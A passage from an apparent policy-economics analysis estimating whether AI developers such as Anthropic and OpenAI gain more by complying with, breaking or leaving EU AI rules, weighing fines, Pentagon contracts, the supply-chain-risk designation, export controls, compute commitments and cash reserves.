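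The 2027 figures for Anthropic assume that its revenue stays at the third-quarter pace. If revenue keeps growing, the saving from breaking the rules grows too, but the maximum fine still depends on the previous year's revenue.

Where the chance needed is over 100%, even a maximum fine every year would cost the developer less than complying, so only exclusion from the market can deter it. This is the case for Anthropic and OpenAI if EU rules cost them 5% of worldwide profit. A maximum fine could deter Google and Meta, because their advertising revenue makes it far larger than anything they could save on their models. They should therefore prefer complying or withholding a model to breaking the rules, unless they think a large fine is almost impossible.

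Fines alone also give Anthropic little reason to leave the EU. It would lose about $4.6 billion of European profit a year, before any income from reselling capacity, to avoid a fine of at most $1.5 billion.

The break-even share also gives the chance of exclusion needed to deter a breach. Leaving fines aside, complying pays if the chance of being shut out for a whole year is at least the break-even share divided by the developer's actual EU share. For Anthropic at 15%, this works out as follows:

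- If g and r are zero, a chance of 2% is enough.
- If g is 5% and r is zero, it takes 36%.
- If g is 5% and r is 50%, it takes 71%.
- If g is 10% and r is 50%, no chance is high enough, because Anthropic would rather leave than comply.

A short exclusion deters much less. If the Commission shut Claude out for two months and Anthropic then corrected the breach, the company would lose a sixth of its annual EU profit, or 2.5% of its annual worldwide profit. If complying cost more than that each year, Anthropic would gain by breaking the rules until the order came, even if it knew the order would come within the year. The EU can change this by acting sooner, keeping the model out for longer, or adding a fine.

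### Growth, reputation, imitation and partial withdrawal

The formula compares profits in a single year, but a developer that leaves also gives up future sales. In November 2025, CNA reported that Anthropic had called EMEA its fastest-growing region. Suppose the EU now supplies 9% of Anthropic's revenue and sales there grow 20% a year faster than elsewhere. The EU share would reach 12.5% after two years. If the break-even share is 10.7%, leaving would be more profitable at first, but complying would be more profitable by then. Customers who had moved to a competitor might not come back, so Anthropic could reasonably accept two years of lower profit to keep them. If sales grew faster outside Europe, the EU share would fall and the argument for staying would weaken.

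Leaving the EU or breaking its rules can also reduce a developer's profit elsewhere by damaging its reputation. According to Reuters, Anthropic warns in its prospectus that measures like those the US government took against it could damage its reputation with customers and investors whatever the outcome. An order from the Commission could do the same. If leaving the EU or receiving such an order cost Anthropic 1% of its profit outside Europe, it would lose another $260 million a year, more than twice K. But some customers might prefer a developer that refused to weaken its product.

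Other countries may copy the EU's rules. A developer avoiding the rules would then have to leave those markets too, while one that had already changed its product for the EU would pay little more to comply elsewhere. On the central assumptions, the UK supplies about 5% of Anthropic's revenue. If the UK adopted the same rules, the share of revenue at stake would rise from 15% to about 20%, and a change that cost Anthropic 8% of its worldwide profit would become worth making even with r at 50%.

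The most important omission for Anthropic and OpenAI is partial withdrawal. Either company could withhold only its newest model and keep selling older ones in Europe. It would still pay most of K, since the older models must also comply by August 2027, but it would avoid changing the new model for customers elsewhere. At an EU share of 15% and an r of zero, withholding the newest model would cost Anthropic 1.5% of worldwide profit if a tenth of its EU revenue depended on having that model. Anthropic would then withhold the model if making it comply cost more than that, but would leave the EU altogether only if the cost exceeded 14.7% of worldwide profit.

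The tenth is an assumption, and the share would probably rise the longer Anthropic withheld the model. Customers can manage with an older model for a few weeks, but after a year they would be comparing it with much newer ones from competitors. If 80% of EU revenue came to depend on having newer models, withholding them would cost Anthropic 12% of its worldwide profit, almost as much as leaving the EU market.

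## Government contracts and government pressure

US government contracts are far too small to replace European sales. Government agencies account for less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, while EU customers account for an estimated 15%. But the US government can influence a developer without paying it, by taking business away, forbidding sales abroad or protecting the company from European enforcement.

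### What the Pentagon contracts are worth

CDAO (2025), the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI, announced agreements in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Meta was not among them. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from combat to logistics, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents obtained through a lawsuit.

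A ceiling is the most the government may spend under an agreement, but it doesn't have to spend that much. When it signed OpenAI's agreement, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) committed $1,999,998, or 1% of the ceiling. It may have committed more since.

At least one smaller contract has brought OpenAI more than that initial $2 million. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million contract for AI training at the military's cyberwarfare branch. Poulson also explains that official records are a poor guide to the total because the July 2025 agreements fall outside the ordinary procurement rules, so the government does not have to list them on its main spending website.

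The less-than-1% figure for Anthropic comes from its draft prospectus, as reported in Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. If the figure refers to 2025, Anthropic's government customers together paid it less than $46 million that year, under a quarter of the Pentagon ceiling.

The next table compares the ceilings, spread over two years, with estimated EU revenue from AI. Anthropic's agreement lasts two years according to Lawfare, and so does OpenAI's according to HigherGov, a database of government contracts. Google's is assumed to last two years too.

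| | Pentagon ceiling per year | Estimated EU AI revenue per year | Ceiling as a share of EU AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (agreement cancelled in 2026) | $0.1 billion | $3.2–7.8 billion | 1–3% |
| OpenAI | $0.1 billion | $5.5–15.4 billion | 1–2% |
| Google | $0.1 billion | $1–5 billion | 2–10% |
| Meta | none | under $0.7 billion | 0% |

At the pace of the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's EU customers spend $200 million in about a week.

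OpenAI and Google may now earn more from the Pentagon than these ceilings suggest. The Intercept found that later amendments added work, but the government blacked out the descriptions. The Pentagon has also made follow-up agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI to use their models on classified networks. But such deals would have to bring in 40 to 56 times the original ceiling every year to match the central estimates of OpenAI's EU revenue ($8.0 billion to $11.2 billion a year).

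Besides paying the companies, the Pentagon can share data with them under the agreements for testing models on military tasks. It can also brief them on its missions and the threats it faces. OpenAI sends engineers to work alongside military staff. This cooperation may help the companies improve their models and win later contracts, so the Pentagon could be worth more to them as a customer than the money it pays.

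### Federal spending on AI as a whole

Even the whole federal AI budget would probably not replace the developers' European sales. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) collected federal contracts from September 2023 to March 2026 whose descriptions mention AI. Under these contracts, the government had committed $7.2 billion to suppliers of every kind. That is about $2.9 billion a year, which is less than the low estimate of Anthropic's EU revenue alone.

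The count misses some spending. A general cloud contract can include Gemini without mentioning AI in its description, and the government gets some models through other companies' software. For example, the Pentagon used Claude on classified networks through Palantir, a data analytics company.

Spending could also grow a great deal. The same contracts have a potential value of $91.8 billion, 98.9% of it at the Department of Defense. Spent in full over five years, that would be about $18 billion a year, slightly more than the central estimates for Anthropic's and OpenAI's EU revenue combined. But the government has so far committed only 8% of the potential value, and much of the money goes to established contractors.

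Even contracts of that size would not by themselves weaken the EU's influence, because a developer can usually sell to both the Pentagon and European customers. They would reduce the cost of leaving the EU market only if computing capacity were too scarce to serve both. In that case, the break-even formula would have a higher r, the fraction of lost EU profit that the developer recovers elsewhere.

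### European governments as customers

OpenAI also works with European governments. In Estonia, about 20,000 secondary school students and 3,000 teachers gained access to an education version of ChatGPT from September 2025, according to OpenAI's *EU Economic Blueprint 2.0* (2026). OpenAI is testing the same product in Greek schools. OpenAI's *The next chapter for AI in the EU* (2026) mentions infrastructure projects in Germany and programmes in Ireland and Slovakia.

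OpenAI does not give prices for these programmes, but the direct revenue is probably small. If Estonia paid the American price of a ChatGPT Plus subscription, $20 a month, for each student and teacher, it would pay $5.5 million a year. Even without the discount schools usually get, that is less than 0.1% of OpenAI's estimated EU revenue. It is also as much as the Pentagon's initial $2.0 million and the Cyber Command contract combined.

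Public contracts make OpenAI more dependent on Europe mainly because they may lead to other sales. Students who learn with ChatGPT may later pay for it or ask their employers to. A government can also make compliance with EU law a condition of its contracts, so a developer that refused to comply could lose public customers before the Commission acted. OpenAI seems to think compliance helps it win such customers, since both documents mention that it was the first American developer to sign the Code of Practice. The dependence is mutual, however, because a government that has built ChatGPT into its schools has a reason to oppose an order to withdraw it.

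### Conditions that come with American contracts

Some American government contracts limit how far a developer can restrict the use of its models. The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government customers. In September 2025 it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses", according to a court petition by Anthropic described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic claims it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

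Civilian agencies may soon demand something similar. Lawfare reports that the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the federal government, has proposed a contract clause that would bar AI systems from refusing work because of their suppliers' "discretionary policies".

The AI Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, which makes a direct conflict between Pentagon contracts and EU rules less likely. A developer can offer the Pentagon a version with fewer restrictions and still meet EU rules for its European customers. This is cheap if the restrictions are in the usage policy or in software around the model. If training has made the model refuse certain tasks, the developer may have to train a separate government version.

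The proposed civilian clause could conflict with the AI Act, whose exemption doesn't cover tax offices or health agencies. A refusal that EU law required might not count as the supplier's own discretionary policy. But the Act usually lets the provider decide how to reduce a risk, so an American agency could argue that the provider chose that particular refusal. If that argument succeeded, the developer would need two versions or have to give up one of the customers.

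### The designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk

The Pentagon dispute shows what the US government can do to a developer that rejects its terms. In February 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 4 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

Such a designation lets the Pentagon exclude the technology from its contracts. One of the laws allows the department to reject bidders whose products or services include a designated technology, according to the law firm Willkie (2026). Hegseth's public statement went further and, read literally, would have forced Nvidia to stop selling Anthropic the chips it needs, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). Axios noted at the time that the formal order could be much narrower.

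The courts have split over the designations. In August, a federal judge in California struck down the one made under defence procurement law, ruling that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's right to free speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports the majority's view that Anthropic's good intentions did not matter because the law depends on what a supplier does, not why. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but the ruling does not ban Claude elsewhere in the government.

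Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

The cancelled contract was the smallest part of the threat to Anthropic's revenue. Its executives told a court that the designation could reduce 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. *Anthropic, OpenAI and Palantir*, an analysis by the consulting firm TBR, points out that losses of this size could come only from other customers. Anthropic's finance chief estimated that the company could lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and others that depend on the Pentagon, according to Republic World's *Anthropic Executives Say Pentagon Blacklisting Could Hit Billions in Sales, Harm Reputation*.

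The specific losses that the executives described were smaller. AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* lists these:

- one customer paused a $15 million deal;
- another cut $5 million from a $10 million deal;
- two financial companies refused to sign deals worth $80 million together unless they could cancel at will;
- Anthropic lowered its forecast of 2026 recurring revenue from the public sector from over $500 million to about $350 million.

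AllMind's page is a second-hand summary, but the last figure fits the prospectus, since $350 million is less than 1% of Anthropic's likely revenue for 2026.

The designation also worried companies that build on Claude. The design software company Figma told investors in May that it might lose government sales because it had used Claude for AI features in products it sells to federal agencies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Spat With US Emerges as Risk Factor for Figma, Others* (2026).

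CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* repeats Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions. Anthropic's quarterly revenue still more than tripled between the first and third quarters of 2026, but the claim could still be true because revenue might have grown even faster without the blacklisting. However, Anthropic made the claim while challenging the blacklisting, which gave it a reason to emphasise the damage.

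### How much punishment would outweigh the EU market

The Pentagon punished Anthropic for limiting military uses of Claude, not for following EU rules. A developer might still fear similar treatment if the administration came to see compliance with the AI Act as disloyal.

The break-even formula can include this risk. If compliance led to punishment that cost the developer a fraction p of its worldwide profit, the break-even share would be:

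(g + p + K/(mR)) / (1 − r)

As before, g is the fraction of worldwide profit lost to product changes or delays, and K/(mR) is the fraction taken by the fixed cost of compliance. The table uses the earlier figures for Anthropic, with annual revenue of $68 billion. Losing all government customers would reduce revenue by at most 1%. The last column uses $3 billion as an example of "several billion" and is calculated as if the lost sales were as profitable as the rest.

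| g | r | No punishment | All government revenue lost | $3 billion of revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 0 | 5.3% | 6.3% | 9.7% |
| 5% | 50% | 10.7% | 12.7% | 19.5% |

At an EU share of 15%, Anthropic would still gain by complying in every case but the last. In the hardest case, with g at 5% and r at 50%, leaving would become the better choice if a punishment cost Anthropic more than about $1.5 billion a year in revenue. If EU rules did not affect the product elsewhere and Anthropic could not resell the capacity, the punishment would have to cost it about $10 billion a year.

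These figures apply only if the punishment is certain. If Anthropic thought it had a one-in-four chance of losing $3 billion, the expected loss would be $750 million, and complying would be profitable even in the hardest case. Anthropic could also reduce the loss by reselling some of the computing capacity that the lost American customers had used.

A smaller company would have been more exposed. In late February, Fortune (2026) cited reports that Anthropic was on track for at least $18 billion of revenue in 2026. Losing $3 billion would have cut that by a sixth, which is more than the EU's estimated share of revenue. Anthropic has grown since then, so the same loss would now be much easier to absorb.

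### Export controls on models

A US export control can stop a developer from selling a model in the EU even if the developer wants to. The EU then cannot influence that model by setting conditions on European sales, because the developer has no such sales to lose. The Commission could still set conditions for the developer's other models.

The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 briefly had this effect in June 2026. Anthropic switched off both models everywhere, so the restrictions also interrupted its US sales. American customers who lose a model have a reason to lobby against the order, which may be one limit on how long a government keeps it in force.

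David Linthicum, a cloud analyst quoted by Fortune (2026), predicted that the dispute would end within 48 hours and resume six weeks later. The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions, but in late October Anthropic was still describing new ones as a risk (Stanciuc, 2026).

Short bans barely change the value of the European market. If Anthropic expected to lose all its EU sales for one month in every year, its effective EU share would fall from 15% to 13.8%. If the ban covered only the newest model and a tenth of EU revenue depended on it, the share would fall by about a tenth of a percentage point. A permanent ban on exporting the best models would matter far more, because a growing part of EU revenue would depend on models Anthropic could not sell there.

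Fear of a ban could also make European buyers rely less on American models. A bank that expects to lose access without warning may sign shorter contracts or keep a second supplier ready, and Anthropic would then have less European revenue to protect.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, all four developers signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. If the auditor's work also served as evidence under the EU's Code of Practice, complying with EU rules would add less cost. But a developer can abandon a voluntary commitment at any time, so the accord gives it less reason to keep up that work than a state law does.

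The accord could also help a developer resist EU rules by letting it argue that American oversight is sufficient. That argument has no legal force in the EU, but it could be useful in trade negotiations.

In its prospectus, Anthropic also mentions a White House framework for unreleased models. If the framework delayed US launches, developers could use that time to finish their EU paperwork, and the European launch would need no extra delay.

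### Trade threats and protection from enforcement

US trade policy could make it safer to break EU rules. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory towards American technology companies. In December 2025, the US Trade Representative named European companies, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral, that could face fees or restrictions in the United States if the EU did not change its approach.

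Such threats put pressure on the Commission, which has to weigh enforcing the AI Act against possible harm to European exporters. They don't change what it costs a developer to comply, but if the Commission enforced the Act less often in response, a developer could keep its European sales without following the rules.

The more compliance costs a developer, the less protection from enforcement it needs to profit from breaking the rules. If g is 5% and r is zero, complying is profitable for Anthropic only if the chance of a year's exclusion from the EU is at least 36%. Trade threats that reduced the chance from 50% to 25% would therefore make breaking the rules profitable. If the only costs of compliance were staff and paperwork, a 2% chance would be enough to deter Anthropic, so the threats would have to stop enforcement almost completely.

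The threats have not stopped the Commission from enforcing its digital rules. It sent its first formal requests for information under the AI Act in August 2026, and Alphabet recorded a $1.0 billion charge in the third quarter for two fines under the Digital Markets Act. The threats may still have made the Commission slower or more lenient, but this is hard to measure because nobody can observe the fines it might otherwise have imposed.

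A developer on bad terms with the US government could also get less help from it in a dispute with the EU. Anthropic told investors that its public positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. The administration might not defend Anthropic against a European fine as readily as it would defend Google or Meta. But if the EU weakened the AI Act in response to trade threats, Anthropic would benefit along with its competitors.

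### The case that disputes with Washington strengthen Europe's influence

A dispute with Washington could also make European customers more valuable to a developer. If the developer loses American business, it depends more on foreign sales, and a varied customer base protects it against hostile decisions by any one government.

The direct effect on the EU share is small. If Anthropic lost $3 billion of its $68 billion annual revenue, all of it in the US, the EU share would rise from 15% to 15.7%.

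The effect on computing capacity could be much larger. If American companies stopped buying Claude, Anthropic would have fewer customers waiting for the capacity it would free by leaving Europe. If it could then replace only 25% of its European profit instead of 50%, the break-even share would fall from 10.7% to 7.1% with g at 5%, making it more attractive to comply with EU rules.

This effect is probably weak now, because Anthropic still has more demand than it can serve. If some defence contractors leave, other American customers can take their place. The effect would be stronger if demand slowed or if Anthropic's new data centres gave it spare capacity.

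The dispute may also have improved Anthropic's reputation with some customers. On 28 February, the day after it came to a head, Claude overtook ChatGPT to become the most popular free app in Apple's American store, according to Booth. But that ranking covers only American consumers and brings in little money by itself. Europeans worried about surveillance may have reacted the same way, but Anthropic has published no regional sales figures for 2026 that would show this.

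European customers also offer limited protection against the US government. They can replace revenue from the Pentagon and its contractors, but Anthropic would lose them under an export control. A developer that expected more export controls would have less reason to pay for compliance in Europe, while one that feared only the loss of American contracts would have more.

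## Compute commitments and investor capital

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had promised its suppliers about $895 billion, almost all of it for computing power. It owes most of this money whether or not it sells in Europe, so leaving the European market would save little. But computing power is scarce, and Anthropic could recover an estimated 19% to 46% of its lost European profit by using the freed capacity for other work. Its cash would otherwise cover the lost sales for years, but it also needs that cash to pay suppliers.

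### What Anthropic has promised to pay

A compute commitment is a long-term contract to pay for computing capacity, often whether or not the buyer uses it. Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026), citing the amended prospectus, reports that Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months to September 2027 and a total of $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The remaining payments run until 2045. After the first year, payments average $116 billion a year until the end of 2030, compared with Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue of $68 billion.

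The table lists the largest contracts, using amounts and terms reported by Infobae and Tom's Hardware.

| Supplier | Amount | Ends | Can Anthropic cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (chip leases) | $161 billion | Five years after delivery | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| SpaceX | Up to $121 billion | 2029 | Yes, on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
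| Amazon | At least $110 billion | 2036 | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | At least $45 billion | 2033 | Only after a serious breach or for capacity not delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $45 billion | 2033 | Only in limited cases, such as late delivery |
| Lambda | $41 billion | 2034 | Partly, if Lambda does not secure a site in time |

About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is subject to cancellation rights or to conditions such as financing and permits, which leaves about $682 billion that is firm. The $895.4 billion total excludes $125 billion to $150 billion of Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031, and more than $20 billion of equipment from the chipmaker AMD.

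Most of these commitments are recent. Anthropic's purchase commitments, excluding leases, rose from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion nine months later, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

### What OpenAI plans to spend

OpenAI's figures are less reliable because they come from investor presentations and describe planned spending instead of signed contracts. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, relays a Financial Times report on a July presentation in which OpenAI expected to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. In February it had given investors a figure of about $600 billion, which may not have covered the same kinds of spending. A larger figure, $1.4 trillion, circulated in late 2025, for example in Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier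 Than OpenAI’s*.

The July presentation projected OpenAI's revenue at roughly $36 billion in 2026 and $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew by the same percentage every year, it would total about $760 billion over the five years, less than the planned spending on computing alone. OpenAI expected to spend $278 billion more than it took in. The gap would be larger if partners did not finance much of the construction.

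On the same growth path, a 16% EU share of revenue would bring OpenAI about $116 billion from 2027 to 2030. If OpenAI lost that revenue and saved nothing by leaving the EU, it would need to raise about 40% more cash than it planned. Most investors would care about that, but the calculation assumes that OpenAI meets a very ambitious forecast.

### Fixed payments make every customer more valuable

Anthropic's compute commitments increase how much it would lose by leaving the EU. On Tom's Hardware's estimates, partner fees and marketing took about 19% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If Anthropic left, it could stop paying those costs on its EU sales, but it would still owe its suppliers for the computing capacity. Its contribution margin on those sales would then be 81% instead of the 45% in the earlier example. If the EU accounted for 15% of its revenue, it would lose $8.3 billion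 of profit a year instead of $4.6 billion.

Fixed payments for computing capacity do not by themselves make compliance more attractive, because they increase the loss from losing customers anywhere, not only in the EU. If EU rules forced a change that drove away 5% of Anthropic's customers worldwide, Anthropic would still have to pay for the capacity those customers had used. Its loss from the change would rise from $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion a year. This almost cancels out the added loss from giving up its EU customers, so the break-even share falls only from 5.3% to 5.2%.

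They do make exclusion from the EU a much stronger threat than a fine. A year without European sales would cost Anthropic more than five times the maximum fine for 2027, compared with three times at the lower margin.

Some of Anthropic's financing also becomes more expensive if its revenue is too low. Under a March 2026 deal, it may pay for part of its Broadcom leases by issuing up to $42 billion of convertible notes, loans that the lender can exchange for shares. UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*, which relays Fortune, reports that the notes carry 9% interest, or 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions. In that case, Broadcom could also convert the notes at 85% of the shares' market price.

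The higher rate would cost about $1.7 billion a year on the full $42 billion. If leaving the EU made Anthropic fail to meet the conditions, the extra interest would be equivalent to losing another 3% of its worldwide revenue. But a product change that slowed sales everywhere could trigger the same penalty, and Anthropic can avoid the penalty by paying Broadcom in cash.

### What the freed capacity is worth

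Scarce compute has the opposite effect. In its prospectus, Anthropic describes a "compute-constrained environment" in which customers want more than it can supply. It usually books capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter, demand exceeded those bookings, and Anthropic bought $5 billion of short-term capacity that cost much more than capacity under its long-term contracts. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic expects future demand to be "limited principally by the availability of compute".

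If a company in that position could replace its European customers at once, r in the break-even formula (the part of the lost EU profit that it recovers elsewhere) would be close to 100%. Anthropic's short-term purchases suggest a lower figure. If it can rent more capacity, it can already serve any waiting customer who pays more than the rental price, so leaving Europe would not bring it those customers. Leaving would only let Anthropic rent less, so the freed capacity is worth what the rental would have cost.

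The cost of serving European customers gives an estimate of that saving. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of Anthropic's compute spending went to serving customers, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. The low estimate applies that 27% to the roughly $9.8 billion Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter. The high estimate assumes that all $5 billion of the short-term capacity went to serving customers, along with 27% of the remaining $4.8 billion.

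| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for serving all customers, per quarter | $2.6 billion | $6.3 billion |
| EU part, at 15% | $0.4 billion | $0.9 billion |
| EU part per year | $1.6 billion | $3.8 billion |
| Share of the $8.3 billion of lost profit (r) | 19% | 46% |
| Break-even share if g is 5% | 6.4% | 9.6% |

At an EU share of 15%, complying is more profitable than leaving as long as g, the worldwide profit lost to product changes or delays, is below about 12% in the low case or 8% in the high case. Scarcity therefore weakens the EU's influence considerably, but a rule would still have to cut profits outside Europe substantially before leaving became more profitable.

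The estimate fails if no more capacity is for sale at any price. Anthropic would then have to turn customers away, and r could be much higher than 46%. In the third quarter, Anthropic rented about half of its compute at short notice, so capacity was still available then. A long-term contract to take over the freed capacity would also be worth less if the chips suited few other users. An analyst at the ratings agency KBRA, quoted by UA.News, considered Google's chips harder to lease to someone else than Nvidia's. This matters only if Anthropic wants to lease the chips out, not if it uses them to run Claude for other customers.

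### What would end the shortage

New capacity could end the shortage soon. Microsoft's deliveries were due to begin in November 2026 and SpaceX's to reach their full level in December, and more chips from Broadcom and AMD will follow in 2027. At full delivery, the SpaceX contract costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year. Anthropic's total compute spending ran at $39 billion a year in the third quarter. Its supply could therefore almost double within months, if a dollar buys as much capacity from SpaceX as from Anthropic's other suppliers and little of the SpaceX capacity was already running in the third quarter.

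Demand would have to grow as quickly to use it all, and growth shows signs of slowing. Revenue rose by 47% in the third quarter, after rising by 144% in the second. Revenue per dollar of compute climbed from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to about $1.73 in the third ($16.96 billion divided by $9.8 billion), partly because short-term capacity was expensive.

More efficient models also save capacity. Anthropic told investors that Opus 5.5 cut the cost of a task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. But customers who pay less per task may give Claude more tasks, so efficiency does not necessarily end a shortage.

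Trouble in the credit markets could prolong it, because some suppliers borrow heavily to buy chips. Anthropic warned that if they lose that financing, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" (quoted in The Business Times, *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*).

If capacity became plentiful, Anthropic's European customers would be harder to replace, and r would fall. It would probably not reach zero immediately, because Anthropic can end the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice and so could save some of the cost of serving Europe if it left. But in a glut Anthropic would want to cancel that contract anyway, and it would then have to pay for nearly all its remaining capacity whether or not it used it. The EU would therefore have the most influence over Anthropic in a slump, when the company has long-term bills and few new customers.

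### Data centres in Europe and the Gulf

The AI Act applies to models on the EU market wherever the computers running them are located, so a data centre in Finland or Ireland gives the Commission no extra power over a model. The data centre could make a fine easier to collect if the developer owns the building or the chips. Google and Meta own large data centres in several member states. Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent capacity, and national authorities cannot normally seize a supplier's property to pay a customer's fine.

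A developer that left the EU market could keep using a European data centre to serve customers elsewhere, since a model running in Finland can answer a question from Texas with a delay of a fraction of a second. It could not do so if a court decided that running the model there counted as putting it into service in the EU.

The host country can apply pressure more directly. It controls building permits, taxes and access to the electricity grid, and in an extreme case it could close the site. These powers belong mainly to the member state, not the Commission, and a government that has attracted a large investment may want to protect it. A data centre in Germany could therefore make the German government less willing to support strict enforcement against the company that uses it.

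The effect of such pressure would depend on who bears the loss if the site closes. If a supplier cannot deliver capacity, the developer usually stops paying for it but needs a replacement, which is expensive in a shortage and cheap in a glut. A host government therefore has the most influence over a developer during a shortage, which is also when European customers are easiest to replace.

In 2025, OpenAI announced large sites in Abu Dhabi, with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, and in Narvik, Norway, which is outside the EU. The Abu Dhabi project gives the government of the United Arab Emirates the same leverage as any other host government. Its state-backed fund MGX has also invested in OpenAI, so the government can offer capital as well as electricity. But the United States requires a licence to export the most advanced chips to the Emirates, so the US government can influence how fast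 the site grows.

Capacity in the Gulf gives OpenAI more computing power to sell. This makes customers scarcer relative to capacity and European sales more valuable, whereas a large group of new customers would compete with the EU market. The Gulf capacity would weaken the EU's influence if the host or its fund made it conditional on something that EU rules forbid, but neither has publicly done so.

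### How long Anthropic could forgo EU sales

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and still held $131.7 billion, with $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments. The newsletter thezvi, which takes these figures from the prospectus, also reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. The company had only $20.3 billion at the end of 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*.

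If leaving the EU cost $8.3 billion a year, $131.7 billion would cover the loss for 16 years, but only if Anthropic did not also need the money for compute. The next table estimates how much Anthropic would have left at the end of 2030 if its revenue stopped growing. The starting balance is the cash held at the end of September plus the proceeds of the November share sale. The estimate assumes that partner fees and marketing rise with revenue and that other non-compute costs stay at their third-quarter level, excluding a $2 billion non-cash charge.

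| October 2026 to December 2030, in billions of dollars | Revenue of $68 billion a year | Revenue of $81 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 288 | 344 |
| Commitments due | 448 | 448 |
| Other costs | 97 | 108 |
| Cash needed beyond revenue | 257 | 212 |
| Cash reserves and share sale, at most | 239 | 239 |
| Left over with EU sales | −18 | 27 |
| Left over without EU sales | −53 | −15 |

With revenue of $81 billion a year, its run-rate in October, Anthropic could pay its bills until 2031. Without EU sales, it would run out of money in the final months of that period unless it cut other spending or raised more, so it could forgo those sales for about four years. With revenue of $68 billion a year, it would run short even with EU sales, though later than without them.

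Both cases use pessimistic revenue assumptions. Anthropic's revenue run-rate grew by $10 billion in October, which is about what EU customers pay it in a year. The company also has bank credit that the table leaves out, and it may not have to meet all of its commitments. But the share sale may raise less than assumed, because existing shareholders were also allowed to sell in the offering and would keep their proceeds. Anthropic will also almost certainly buy more compute than it has committed to.

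Anthropic's cash reserve could easily cover a short dispute. Six months without EU sales would cost the company about $4.1 billion, or 3% of the cash it had in September. The Commission could not force it to give in quickly by cutting off those sales, as it could with a firm that needed each month's sales to pay its staff. The reserve lets Anthropic hold out longer, but it doesn't change which choice earns the company more.

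### OpenAI depends on new capital

OpenAI is less able to absorb the loss of EU revenue. It lost $39 billion in 2025, according to Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026). Its reported revenue and costs imply an operating loss of about $21 billion, which means much of the rest was probably not money spent on running the business. OpenAI expects to use up $278 billion in cash by 2030, an average of $56 billion a year. Losing its EU revenue, an estimated $8.0 billion to $11.2 billion a year, would raise its yearly cash needs by 14% to 20% before any savings.

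A stock market listing would have given OpenAI access to many more investors. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, favoured waiting until 2027 because of missed growth targets and $600 billion of infrastructure commitments, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027* (2026). In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the listing until the company could make "confident safety decisions". Until it lists, OpenAI has to raise money from technology companies, state investment funds and other private investors.

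That may be getting harder. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI had cut its funding target and had raised about $11 billion of the $20 billion it wanted. Radar Digital is a minor site, and the figure needs confirmation. If it is right, OpenAI's annual EU sales are nearly as large as the amount it had raised in that round.

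Investors judge a company partly by its revenue growth, so leaving the EU could put off the investors a developer needs. OpenAI would have to explain a sudden loss of about a sixth of its revenue in the middle of a funding round. Investor capital could free a developer from depending on the EU market only after it had raised the money, and OpenAI has yet to do most of its fundraising.

### Alphabet and Meta pay from advertising

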